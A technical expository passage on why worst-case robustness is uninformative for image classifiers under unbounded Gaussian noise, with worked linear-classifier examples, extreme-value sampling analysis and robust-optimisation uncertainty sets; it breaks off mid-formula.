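# Worst-case robustness when perturbations have no upper bound

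## Random perturbations, their support, and what robustness measures

Robustness, in machine learning, is the degree to which a model keeps giving correct outputs when its inputs change a little. For example, an image classifier that recognises a photograph of a cat may mislabel a slightly altered copy, sometimes one that a person could hardly tell from the original. Researchers mainly measure robustness in two ways. They test the model on the most damaging alteration they can find up to some size, or they average its performance over random alterations. Random alterations often come from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve), which sets no upper limit on their size, and without a limit it is not obvious what "the most damaging alteration" refers to.

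### Losses, perturbations and two ways to score them

A classifier is a function $h$ that takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and returns a label. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has $d = 3{,}072$. A loss $\ell(h(x), y)$ measures how bad the output is when the correct label is $y$, with larger values for worse outputs. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the label is wrong and 0 when it is right, so it never exceeds 1 however much the input changes. Cross-entropy, the loss that most networks minimise in training, is computed from the probabilities the model assigns to the labels and grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

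A perturbation $\delta$ is another list of $d$ numbers, and the classifier receives $x + \delta$ in place of $x$. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) assume that the altered input keeps the label of the clean one, as most work on random corruption does. This assumption is plainly right for faint grain on a photograph, but it is only a convention when the noise hides the picture.

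To limit the size of $\delta$ one needs a norm. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the ordinary length of a vector; another common choice is the size of the largest entry. A norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains every perturbation whose norm is at most $\epsilon$, and the worst-case loss over it is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

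With the 0-1 loss, the worst-case loss over the ball is 1 if at least one perturbation in the ball fools the classifier, and 0 otherwise. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) calls the average of this worst-case loss over the data the adversarial risk.

Evaluators usually can't compute the maximum loss of a neural network exactly, so they run a search and report the worst loss they find. This is only a lower bound on the maximum, and it can be loose. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) searched harder against a defence for small colour images, and its accuracy fell from 75% under the original evaluation to below 10%.

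The average loss needs a probability distribution $P$ from which to draw $\delta$, the perturbation distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim P}\big[\ell\big(h(x+\delta),\, y\big)\big].$$

With the 0-1 loss, this average is the failure probability $p$, the chance that a random perturbation of $x$ makes the model err. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines an error using the scores that a network computes for each class. The model fails when the highest score among the wrong classes equals or exceeds the score of the right class.

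Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, compared the worst-case and average-case formulas and noted that the field had mostly treated them as separate subjects. Critics object that the worst case gives too much weight to extremes and that the average is not robust enough.

Research on random perturbations is newer and less extensive. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the first benchmark for training methods that aim at probabilistic robustness, which is measured by the failure probability. It compared 229 trained models on seven datasets. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) estimates an upper bound, which holds with high probability, on a network's mean squared error under a given amount of input noise. Its method treats the network as a black box, querying it without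 needing access to its internals.

### An attacker or a process

Which formula fits depends a good deal on where $\delta$ comes from.

An attacker chooses the perturbation and may know the model's weights, so they can search for one that does harm even if a random draw would almost never produce it. The norm ball roughly describes what the attacker can do without being noticed. Security researchers call such a description a threat model. Uesato and colleagues add a practical reason for keeping the radius small. The true label does not change within a small enough neighbourhood, so a search can identify mistakes without anyone checking the labels.

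Elsewhere a physical process draws $\delta$. A radio link flips some bits in a transmitted image, and a camera sensor adds noise to every picture. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, trace the sensor noise to two sources. Shot noise arises because photons arrive at random times, and read noise comes from the readout electronics, which engineers model as Gaussian with mean zero. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) fits such a model to a prototype camera by taking 100 pictures under identical conditions and measuring how a pixel's variance grows with its brightness. In the fitted model, a pixel of true brightness $x$ is recorded as a Gaussian draw with mean $x$ and variance $\lambda_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{shot}}\,x$. Neither variance term depends on the weights of the classifier that later receives the picture.

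The variance in that model rises with brightness. Most theoretical work instead uses noise with the same variance everywhere, which Bhatt and Kaiser criticize as physically unrealistic. Noise in real cameras can also depend on what is in the scene, as they found on one phone whose image processor smoothed uniform areas even in supposedly raw files. Equal-variance Gaussian noise remains the standard test case largely because it allows exact calculations, but any result calculated this way depends on that simplification.

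Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, uses the worst case for malicious settings and questions of security, and the failure probability for benign settings, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. This seems right as a first approximation, but the same model can face both settings. A car's camera has sensor noise in every frame and occasionally records a road sign that somebody has tampered with.

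### The support of a distribution

The worst-case formula uses a set of perturbations and no probabilities, so applying it to random noise requires deriving a set from the noise distribution. The natural candidate is the distribution's support, which is the smallest closed set that contains a draw with probability one. For example, the support is a cube if every entry of $\delta$ is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and it is a norm ball if $\delta$ is uniform over that ball.

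The support of Gaussian noise is the whole space. The density is tiny far from the centre but nowhere zero, so every region with any volume, however remote, has positive probability. In 3,072 dimensions with a standard deviation of 0.1 per entry, a draw longer than 10 has a probability below $10^{-700}$, yet perturbations of that length belong to the support just as typical ones do.

Much of the literature avoids the issue by defining robustness measures over a bounded set of perturbations. Zhao defines the failure probability for random perturbations inside a norm ball, as do Zhang and colleagues.

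### What Gaussian noise looks like in 3,072 dimensions

In the simplest kind of random perturbation, each entry of $\delta$ is an independent Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.1$, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every pixel changes somewhat, but about 68% of the entries lie within 0.1 of zero and 99.7% within 0.3. The largest of all 3,072 entries is typically about 0.37 in absolute value.

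The squared length of the whole vector is the sum of its squared entries. Each squared entry averages $\sigma^2$, so the squared length averages $d\sigma^2$ and the length is close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Here that is 0.1 × 55.4 = 5.54, which matches the figure Ford and colleagues give for images of this size. The length barely varies because, with so many entries, the large and small squares balance out. Its standard deviation is only about $\sigma/\sqrt{2} = 0.07$, whatever the dimension, and more than 99.9% of draws have a length between 5.3 and 5.8. Practically none land near the origin, even though values near zero are the most likely for each individual entry.

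Now fix one direction, a vector $u$ of length 1, before drawing the noise. The distance that the noise moves the input along $u$ is

$$u^\top\delta = u_1\delta_1 + u_2\delta_2 + \dots + u_d\delta_d.$$

This is a sum of independent Gaussian terms, so it is also Gaussian, and its variance is $\sigma^2(u_1^2 + \dots + u_d^2) = \sigma^2$, which does not depend on the dimension. A perturbation of length 5.54 typically moves the input by only about 0.1 along a direction fixed beforehand, because it spreads its length over thousands of directions. The angle between the perturbation and the fixed direction is usually within a degree or two of a right angle.

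Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved a consequence of this for linear classifiers. At a fixed small error rate, such as 1%, the length of random noise that a linear classifier withstands exceeds the length of the shortest fooling perturbation by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{d}$. They also measured the gap on a linear classifier that tells handwritten 4s from 5s. An attacker needed a perturbation of average length 0.08 to flip the label, while random perturbations could reach an average length of 0.97 before more than 1% of them flipped it. The calculation above gives nearly the same number, 0.08 × 28 / 2.33 = 0.96. Here $\sqrt{d} = 28$ because the images have 28 × 28 pixels, and 2.33 appears because 1% of a Gaussian lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean.

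### A classifier small enough to compute by hand

A linear classifier computes a score $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and returns one label if the score is positive and the other label otherwise. The inputs with score zero form a flat boundary, and Fawzi and colleagues note that the distance from $x$ to that boundary is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$. Let $d = 3{,}072$ and let the weight vector $w$ have length 1, so that the distance is $|f(x)|$. An input that the classifier labels correctly with a score of 0.5 is then at distance $m = 0.5$ from the boundary.

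An attacker would push the input straight toward the boundary with $\delta = -0.5\,w$. If all the weights have the same size, this shifts each pixel value by 0.009, or roughly two steps on the usual 0–255 scale, which nobody would see.

Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ is visibly grainy and about eleven times as long as the shortest perturbation that changes the label, but its direction is random. The score of the noisy input is $0.5 + w^\top\delta$, where $w^\top\delta$ is the component of the noise along one fixed direction. This component is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the classifier fails when it is −0.5 or lower, which is five standard deviations below the mean. The noise in the other 3,071 directions does not affect the label.

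The function $\Phi$ turns "five standard deviations below" into a probability. $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a Gaussian draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 comes out at $t$ or lower:

$$\Phi(t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_{-\infty}^{t} e^{-s^2/2}\, ds.$$

It is the area under the bell curve to the left of $t$, so $\Phi(0)$ is one half. Dividing the component by $\sigma$ brings it to this standard scale, and the failure probability is

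$$p = \Pr\big(w^\top\delta \le -m\big) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi(-5) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-7}.$$

That is about one failure in 3.5 million draws. A camera filming this one scene at 30 frames a second, with fresh noise in each frame, would produce an error about once every 32 hours.

Only the ratio $m/\sigma$ enters the formula, and $\Phi$ falls off steeply, so the answer is very sensitive to the noise level. For the same classifier and the same input:

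| Noise $\sigma$ | $m/\sigma$ | Failure probability $p$ | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.00000029 | 3.5 million draws |
| 0.125 | 4 | 0.000032 | 32,000 draws |
| 0.167 | 3 | 0.0013 | 740 draws |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.023 | 44 draws |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.16 | 6 draws |

An engineer who measured $\sigma$ as 0.1 when it was 0.125 would understate the failure rate by a factor of 110. A very small $p$ reflects the noise model at least as much as the classifier.

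With the 0-1 loss, the average loss of this classifier at this input is $p$. Its worst-case loss against an attacker is 0 for every norm ball of radius below 0.5, and 1 from 0.5 upwards. Gaussian noise has no maximum radius, so its worst case needs another definition. Uesato and colleagues define the worst-case risk over a data distribution as the largest loss anywhere in its support, and one could do the same for the noise. One could also take the essential supremum, the smallest level that the loss exceeds only with probability zero. Both definitions give a worst-case loss of 1 here, because the support of the noise is all of 3,072-dimensional space and the classifier errs with positive probability, even though it errs on only one draw in 3.5 million.

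## Why the worst case over Gaussian noise says nothing about the model

The linear classifier of the running example scores 1 in the worst case over Gaussian noise, and so does nearly every other classifier. Rice and colleagues write that adversarial loss is "not meaningful" for Gaussian perturbations because the worst one can lie arbitrarily far from the input. Their conclusion is right except for a few models and losses, but distance is only part of the reason.

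### The argument step by step

Let $x$ be an input with correct label $y$, and suppose the classifier returns at least two different labels, each on a region of positive volume, as any useful classifier does.

1. The worst case ranges over every perturbation in the support of the noise.
2. The support of Gaussian noise is the whole space, so $x + \delta$ can be any point.
3. On some region of positive volume, the classifier returns a label other than $y$.
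4. A Gaussian draw moves $x$ into that region with positive probability, however small, so the worst-case 0-1 loss at $x$ is 1.

The worst-case loss over Gaussian noise doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. A carefully trained network and one with random weights both have a worst-case loss of 1 on every input, as long as each outputs at least two different labels across the input space, so their adversarial risks are equal.

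The third step requires only one point where a wrong class scores strictly highest. A neural network's class scores vary continuously with the input, so that class also scores highest throughout a small ball around the point, and a ball has positive volume. In practice, models make errors much nearer the original image than the argument requires. Ford and colleagues added noise with $\sigma = 0.04$ to one image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and their model labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog". At $\sigma = 0.08$, another model mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a larger ImageNet image for a miniature poodle.

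Even a perfect classifier would have a worst-case error of 1. Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a cat and $x'$ is a photograph of a dog at distance 10 from it. The perturbation $\delta = x' - x$ turns the first picture into the second. By the usual convention, the noisy input keeps the label of the clean one, so a classifier that correctly calls the result a dog is counted as wrong. The same happens for every slightly different picture of that dog, and those pictures fill a region of positive volume. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise would have to move the input 100 standard deviations toward the dog, which has a probability below $10^{-2{,}000}$, but the worst case counts the error in full no matter how unlikely it is.

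### Supremum and essential supremum

"Worst" can mean two things here. The supremum of the loss over a set of perturbations is the smallest number that no loss in the set exceeds. It equals the maximum whenever there is one. The other meaning is the essential supremum, which in symbols is

$$\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{\delta \sim P}\, \ell\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) = \inf\Big\{\, t : \Pr_{\delta \sim P}\big[\ell\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) > t\big] = 0 \Big\}.$$

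The essential supremum can't be larger than the supremum over the support, so Robey and colleagues describe it as a weaker adversary. They also point out that the scale Rice and colleagues built between the average and the worst case formally ends at the essential supremum. Rice and colleagues had equated that end with adversarial loss by assuming a smooth loss, which excludes the 0-1 loss.

The distinction does not matter for a continuous loss and Gaussian noise. If the loss exceeds $t$ at one point, it exceeds $t$ in a small ball around that point, and the noise lands in that ball with positive probability.

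The two definitions give different values when the set of failures is not empty but has probability zero under the noise. *It begins with a boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two data points in the plane, one from each class, and uniform noise on a small disc around each. The classifier sensibly puts its boundary midway between the points, but it mislabels a single point, which is one of the two data points. The supremum over the disc around that point is 1, but the essential supremum is 0 because a random draw has probability zero of hitting a single point. Averaged over the data, the adversarial risk is one half, while the version with the essential supremum is zero even though the classifier mislabels half of its clean data.

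The essential supremum depends on the distribution only through which sets have probability zero. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, give an example with two data points at −1 and 1 on a line, with different labels, and an attacker who can move either point by a little more than 1. The attacker's two ranges overlap, so every classifier fails on at least one of the points. If the supremum is replaced by the essential supremum with respect to the data distribution, which gives all its probability to −1 and 1, the classifier's behavior between the two points no longer counts, and a boundary at 0 has a risk of zero.

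In the same paper, Bungert and colleagues prove that the two definitions can agree. If the reference distribution covers everything within the attacker's reach and a mild regularity condition holds, relabelling a set of probability zero is enough to make the supremum and the essential supremum over the attacker's open ball equal at every data point. For ordinary Euclidean space, they suggest adding a Gaussian to the data distribution. They don't specify the Gaussian's width, and the result doesn't depend on it.

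### The noise level drops out

The width doesn't matter because all distributions with positive density everywhere have the same sets of probability zero. Let $P$ and $Q$ be two such distributions. If a set has zero volume, the integral of any density over it is zero, so it has probability zero under both. If it has positive volume, the integral of a positive density over it is positive, so it has positive probability under both. Now apply this to the set of perturbations whose loss exceeds a level $t$. The levels that the loss exceeds with probability zero are the same under $P$ as under $Q$, and so is the smallest of them:

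$$\operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{\delta \sim P}\, \ell\big(h(x+\delta), y\big) = \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{\delta \sim Q}\, \ell\big(h(x+\delta), y\big).$$

Gaussian noise therefore has the same worst case at $\sigma = 0.001$ as at $\sigma = 1{,}000$. In the running example, the boundary is 500 standard deviations away when $\sigma = 0.001$, and the failure probability is about $10^{-54{,}290}$. When $\sigma = 1{,}000$, the failure probability is 0.4998. The essential supremum is 1 in both cases. It is 0 when there is no noise and 1 for every $\sigma > 0$.

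The input drops out for the same reason. The noisy input $x + \delta$ is itself a Gaussian draw, centred on $x$, and moving the centre leaves the density positive everywhere. A sharp photograph of a cat and a barely recognisable one get the same score, since only the label enters. Averaging over the data gives

$$\text{risk} = \sum_y \pi_y \cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,h \text{ returns a label other than } y \text{ on a region of positive volume}\,\big],$$

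where $\pi_y$ is the share of the data with label $y$ and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A classifier that returns two or more labels on regions of positive volume has a risk of 1. A classifier that always returns the same label $c$ has a risk of $1 - \pi_c$, which is 0.9 for ten equally common classes. So the criterion does distinguish between models in one case, and there it gets the order backwards. Anyone who trained a model to minimise this risk would end up with one that ignores its input.

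This problem need not arise with bounded noise. In 2023, Bungert and colleagues proved that if classifiers are allowed to fail on a small share of perturbations, the lowest achievable risk approaches the lowest adversarial risk over a ball as that share shrinks to zero. The theorem requires the noise to stay within the ball and its support to include the whole ball, along with a technical condition on how the noise around different data points overlaps. Gaussian noise violates the first requirement for a ball of any radius.

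### Other losses, regression and rejection

With the 0-1 loss, all useful classifiers have the same worst case. Some other losses distinguish between them, but for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Suppose a two-class network never assigns any label a probability above 0.99, though it comes arbitrarily close to 0.99 for both labels somewhere in the input space. Its worst-case cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Rescaling the outputs to cap probabilities at 0.9 lowers the worst case to $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$, and can leave the label on every input unchanged. The worst case improves because the network is less confident in the wrong label where that confidence is most extreme, which may be far from any photograph.

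Regression, where the model predicts a number, makes matters worse because the loss usually has no ceiling. Bungert and colleagues write down an adversarial version in their 2021 paper, with the absolute error as the loss and a ball of radius $\epsilon$ for the attacker. For a linear predictor $w^\top x + b$ and the Euclidean norm, the worst error over that ball works out at

$$|w^\top x + b - y| + \epsilon\,\|w\|.$$

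This quantity is useful because it combines how badly the predictor fits the clean input with how steeply its output changes. But as the radius goes to infinity, so does the second term for every predictor with $w \neq 0$. Over Gaussian noise, a nearly flat predictor with $\|w\| = 0.001$ and a very steep one with $\|w\| = 1{,}000$ therefore have the same infinite worst-case error. Only the constant predictor has a finite one. The average squared error under the same noise is $(w^\top x + b - y)^2 + \sigma^2\|w\|^2$, which is finite and distinguishes the flat predictor from the steep one.

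A more promising approach is to let the model decline to answer when an input is too unlike its training data. This removes the remote regions that Rice and colleagues were worried about, but the worst-case score is still 1. If a rejection counts as an error, noise that carries the input far enough away produces one. If rejections don't count as errors, the model still has to accept photographs of dogs to classify them, and Gaussian noise can turn the cat into any of those photographs. To avoid this, the model would have to reject any input far from the clean input $x$, but it can't measure that distance because it receives only $x + \delta$. Rejection may well lower the failure probability, which is a real gain that the worst-case score doesn't measure.

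### Clipping pixels to the allowed range

Pixel values in real images have limits, and software that adds noise usually clips the result to the allowed range, so a pixel at 1.07 becomes 1. The clipped image always lies in the cube $[0,1]^d$, which is compact (closed and bounded), but this does not solve the problem.

Clipping the noisy image to the valid pixel range doesn't make the worst case informative, because the support is still the entire cube. Before clipping, each pixel can take any value, and clipping leaves values inside the range unchanged. Every region of positive volume in the cube therefore keeps positive probability, and the cube contains every photograph that this format can store, including every photograph of a dog. The shortest perturbation that fools the linear classifier changes each pixel by only 0.009, so it stays inside the cube unless some pixels are already almost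 black or almost white. If all the pixels are mid-grey, clipping is rare at $\sigma = 0.1$, and the failure probability stays practically the same.

Clipping helps in one way, by making the linear predictor's worst error finite, because a continuous loss on a compact set has a finite maximum. That maximum is the largest error anywhere in the cube, which still depends on neither $x$ nor $\sigma$. Clipping also piles up draws on the faces of the cube, which have zero volume but now have positive probability. This happens for every $\sigma$ above zero, so all clipped Gaussians again share the same sets of probability zero.

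Rounding each colour value to the usual 256 levels leaves $256^{3{,}072}$ possible images of the size in the running example, or roughly $10^{7{,}398}$. Noise can turn any of them into any other, so the worst case over the noise is the worst case over all of them.

### The worst of n draws

Nobody can search an unbounded set of perturbations. An evaluator might instead draw $n$ perturbations at random and report the worst loss among them. This figure is finite and can differ between models, but it also differs between evaluators.

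For the linear classifier, the push toward the boundary is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that it exceeds $t$ standard deviations is roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, ignoring a factor that varies more slowly. Among $n$ draws, about $n e^{-t^2/2}$ exceed $t$ standard deviations, which equals one when $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}$. So the largest push among the $n$ draws is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$.

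This rough formula overshoots. Lei, Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the convergence rate of normal extremes*, work with the standard correction, which centres the maximum at

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{2\ln n} - \frac{\ln\ln n + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln n}}\right).$$

The maximum, centred here and suitably rescaled, approaches the Gumbel distribution very slowly. Based on the leading term of the formula that Lei and colleagues prove, the largest gap between the true cumulative probabilities and the Gumbel ones shrinks only from about 1.1% to 1.0% as $n$ goes from a million to a billion.

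For the running example, with $\sigma = 0.1$ and the boundary at distance 0.5:

| Draws $n$ | Farthest push, rough formula | Farthest push, corrected | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.03% |
| 1 million | 0.53 | 0.48 | 25% |
| 10 million | 0.57 | 0.52 | 94% |
| 1 billion | 0.64 | 0.60 | over 99.99% |

The first failure takes 3.5 million draws on average, so an evaluator who stops at 1,000 will almost certainly report a worst-case loss of 0. Another who takes a billion draws will report 1 for the same classifier and the same noise. Additional draws push the input very little farther. Pushing it a distance of 1 instead of 0.5 would take around $10^{23}$ draws.

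Testing on sampled noise also fails to find the arbitrarily distant perturbations that make the theoretical worst case meaningless. The length of a draw stays so close to 5.54 that even the longest of a million draws is only about 5.9.

It is more useful to read the worst of $n$ draws as an estimate of a quantile of the loss. *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (Hansen, 2020) shows that, for any continuous distribution, the cumulative probability at the largest of $n$ draws averages $n/(n+1)$. With 999 draws, therefore, an average of 99.9% of the loss distribution lies below the worst loss observed. An evaluator who reports that loss has in effect accepted a failure rate of about one in a thousand without choosing it, and it would be better to choose the rate deliberately.

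The result also depends heavily on the tail of the noise. Hansen distinguishes three cases:

- If the noise has a hard upper limit, the sampled maximum closes in on that limit. For a uniform distribution the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.
- If the tail falls off faster than any power of the distance, the maximum keeps growing, but slowly. Gaussian noise belongs here, and its maximum goes from about 3.1 to about 4.8 standard deviations between a thousand and a million draws.
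- If the chance of exceeding $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$, the maximum grows as $N^{1/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 3$, a thousand times as many draws give a maximum ten times as large.

Suppose that the push toward the boundary followed Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with an $x^{-3}$ tail, scaled to keep the standard deviation at 0.1. The linear classifier would then fail about once in 620 draws, compared with once in 3.5 million under Gaussian noise. The essential supremum does not reflect this large practical difference, because both distributions have positive density everywhere.

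### When the worst case is still the right measure

An attacker who can choose $\delta$ freely will aim for the worst case, however improbable it is under some noise distribution. Specifying $\sigma$ therefore adds nothing to a claim about such an attacker, and the limit on $\delta$ has to come from the threat model. Without a limit, the attacker can replace the cat image with a dog image, and every classifier that returns more than one label fails again.

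When a perturbation is random, no adversary chooses it to maximise the error. Bungert and colleagues showed formally in 2021 that when the noise has the same distribution around every input, the average error under it equals the ordinary error on noisy data, whose distribution is the original one blurred by the noise.

They also describe a mixed case, in which nature draws one perturbation and an adversary decides whether to use it or leave the input alone. Here the noise distribution matters again. At an input that the classifier gets right, the adversary uses the draw only when it causes an error, so the expected loss is exactly the failure probability $p$. If the adversary sees $n$ draws and picks the most damaging, the expected loss becomes $1 - (1-p)^n$. These are the percentages in the last column of the table, but $n$ is now the number of draws available to the adversary instead of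 the number the evaluator could run. Someone who can only resubmit the same picture through a noisy channel 1,000 times has a 0.03% chance of fooling the linear classifier at least once.

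## Bounding the noise

The most common way to keep the worst case meaningful is to assume that no perturbation is longer than some radius $R$. The support is then bounded, and an evaluator can use the tools built for norm balls. People make this assumption for different reasons. Sometimes the noise really has a limit, sometimes they truncate its distribution, and sometimes they leave the distribution unbounded but test only perturbations within $R$.

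### Physical limits, truncation and high-probability sets

The best reason to assume bounded noise is a physical limit on it. Rounding a pixel to the nearest of 256 levels moves it by at most half a step, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 3,072 pixels, rounding can move the input a distance of at most 0.002 × √3,072 ≈ 0.11. The linear classifier in the running example has its boundary at distance 0.5, so we can prove without using probabilities that no rounding error changes its output.

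Saturation, where a sensor records its largest value whenever it receives too much light, is a much weaker limit. As with clipping, the noise can still turn a photograph into any other photograph.

Truncation changes the noise model. It discards all draws outside a bounded set $S$ and scales up the density $q$ inside, so that the total probability is 1 again (renormalisation):

$$q_S(\delta) = \frac{q(\delta)}{\Pr(\delta \in S)} \ \text{ for } \delta \in S, \qquad q_S(\delta) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

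The effect of truncation depends on where the cut falls. In the running example, a ball of radius 5.76 holds 99.9% of the noise, and truncating to it changes the failure probability of $2.9 \times 10^{-7}$ by less than 1%. Truncating the noise in each pixel at ±0.1, one standard deviation, leaves noise with a standard deviation of only 0.054 per pixel. For a classifier with equal weights, the failure probability then drops to about $10^{-20}$, although the classifier is no better.

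Truncating to the valid pixel range can also bias the noise. In an all-black image, truncation removes the lower half of every pixel's bell curve, so the noise brightens each pixel by 0.08 on average. These shifts are all in the same direction, so they add up to a movement of 4.4 along the direction of overall brightness, almost nine times the distance to the boundary in the running example. If the classifier's weights were all equal and negative, it would fail on almost every draw.

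A high-probability set leaves the noise model alone. The evaluator picks a set $S$ that contains a draw with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, tests the model inside it, and accepts that anything may happen outside. (From here on, $\varepsilon$ is the share of the noise outside the set, and $R$ or $r$ is a radius.)

### The accounting rule

A failure happens either inside $S$ or outside it, so

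$$p = \Pr(\text{failure and } \delta \in S) + \Pr(\text{failure and } \delta \notin S) \le \Pr(\text{failure and } \delta \in S) + \varepsilon.$$

The total failure probability is at most the failure probability inside the set $S$ plus $\varepsilon$. If no perturbation in $S$ causes a failure, then $p \le \varepsilon$. This holds for every classifier, noise distribution and set. *Learning-based Robust Optimization* (2017) proves the same rule for decisions that must satisfy a constraint with probability $1-\varepsilon$. When the distribution is unknown, the set can be constructed from data. *Nonparametric Estimation of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2020) gives a method for constructing sets with a chosen probability mass, with guarantees for finite samples.

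By the same rule, the failure probability $p_S$ under the truncated distribution differs from $p$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose a model fails on one draw in a million after an evaluator has cut off 0.1% of the noise. Without knowing how the model behaves on the removed noise, the evaluator can claim only that it fails on at most about one draw in a thousand under the original noise. For a camera that runs at 30 frames a second, 0.1% is 2,592 frames a day.

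In high dimensions, a smaller $\varepsilon$ barely enlarges the ball, because the length of the noise varies so little. Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 0.1% to one in a million raises the radius only from 5.76 to 5.88. Most of the radius is needed to contain noise of typical length.

The linear classifier shows how conservative this rule is. Its shortest fooling perturbation has length 0.5, so the worst-case loss over the ball of radius 5.76 is 1, and the rule yields only $p \le 1$. The classifier fails the test although it errs on only 3 draws in 10 million. To pass, it would need its boundary more than 5.76 away, where the failure probability is below $10^{-700}$. A margin of 0.31, or 3.09 standard deviations, is enough to survive 99.9% of draws. The test requires a much larger margin because the ball includes a push of 5.76 straight toward the boundary, which real noise practically never produces.

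Shrinking the ball is unsafe for an arbitrary classifier. A ball of radius 5 holds fewer than one draw in 100 trillion, so a classifier could be right throughout that ball, wrong everywhere outside it, and fail on almost every draw. More generally, if a set misses a share $\varepsilon$ of the noise, a classifier that is right everywhere inside the set and wrong everywhere outside it fails with probability exactly $\varepsilon$. Using a smaller set safely therefore requires some knowledge of the failure region's shape.

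### Smaller sets with the same guarantee

Robust optimisation, a branch of operations research, has studied this problem for decades. A planner often wants a requirement to hold with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, which is called a chance constraint. Chance constraints are usually hard to compute, so the planner instead makes the requirement hold for every value in an "uncertainty set". If the set contains the actual value with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the chance constraint is satisfied. *Learning-based Robust Optimization* acknowledges that this much coverage isn't necessary, and a set that provides it can be prohibitively large.

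*Probabilistic Guarantees in Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, den Hertog and Pauphilet, 2021) connects the guarantee to the geometry of the set. A linear classifier fails on a half-space, everything on the wrong side of a flat boundary. If the classifier passes the test on $S$, this half-space lies outside $S$. So passing the test guarantees a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$ if every half-space outside $S$ has at most that probability, however little of the noise $S$ contains.

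To find the most dangerous half-space, take each direction $u$, measure how far $S$ extends that way, and keep the smallest result. Bertsimas and colleagues call this number the robust complexity of the set:

$$\kappa(S) = \min_{\|u\|=1}\ \max_{z \in S}\ u^\top z.$$

Suppose the entries of the noise are independent and have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Then any linear classifier that passes the test on $S$ fails with probability at most $e^{-\kappa(S)^2/2\sigma^2}$. For a ball, $\kappa$ is the radius. Setting the bound equal to $\varepsilon$ gives a sufficient radius of $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$, which does not depend on the dimension. With $\sigma = 0.1$ in 3,072 dimensions:

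| Accepted failure rate $\varepsilon$ | Radius of the ball that holds $1-\varepsilon$ of the noise | Radius sufficient for linear classifiers | Margin a linear classifier actually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.63 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 5.71 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 5.76 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 5.88 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The ball of radius 0.37 contains less than $10^{-2{,}900}$ of the noise, yet a linear classifier that passes the test on this ball is guaranteed to survive 99.9% of draws. The guarantee also holds if the noise instead moves every pixel up or down by exactly 0.1, with equal chances, even though every draw then has length 5.54 and lies outside the ball.

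The test is still somewhat conservative. The classifier with margin 0.5 narrowly fails the test for one in a million, although its true failure rate is lower than that. Once the classifier is known, Bertsimas and colleagues replace the worst direction with the actual one, which gives a bound of $e^{-0.5^2/(2 \times 0.1^2)} = 3.7 \times 10^{-6}$, about 13 times the true failure rate.

The shape of the set matters too. A cube that allows ±0.37 in every pixel has the same robust complexity as the ball of radius 0.37, because both extend 0.37 along each pixel's axis. The same guarantee therefore applies to both. But to pass the test, a classifier with equal weights must withstand a perturbation of size 20.6 on the cube, compared with 0.37 on the ball.

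In practice, nobody knows the noise distribution exactly, so Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014), in *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, build sets from samples. They assume, for example, that the entries are independent, use a statistical test to find which distributions are compatible with the data, and then construct a set whose guarantee holds for all of them. The sets shrink as data accumulate, and in experiments on portfolios and queues they performed significantly better than traditional sets. However, as the 2021 paper points out, the assumptions and the test determine the shape of the set, so the planner can't choose one that is convenient to compute with.

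The scenario approach does without a set. The planner draws $N$ perturbations and requires the condition to hold for each. For constraints that are convex in the decision, the 2021 paper gives a sufficient number of draws,

$$N \ge 2L + \frac{2L}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{2}{\varepsilon} + \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\beta},$$

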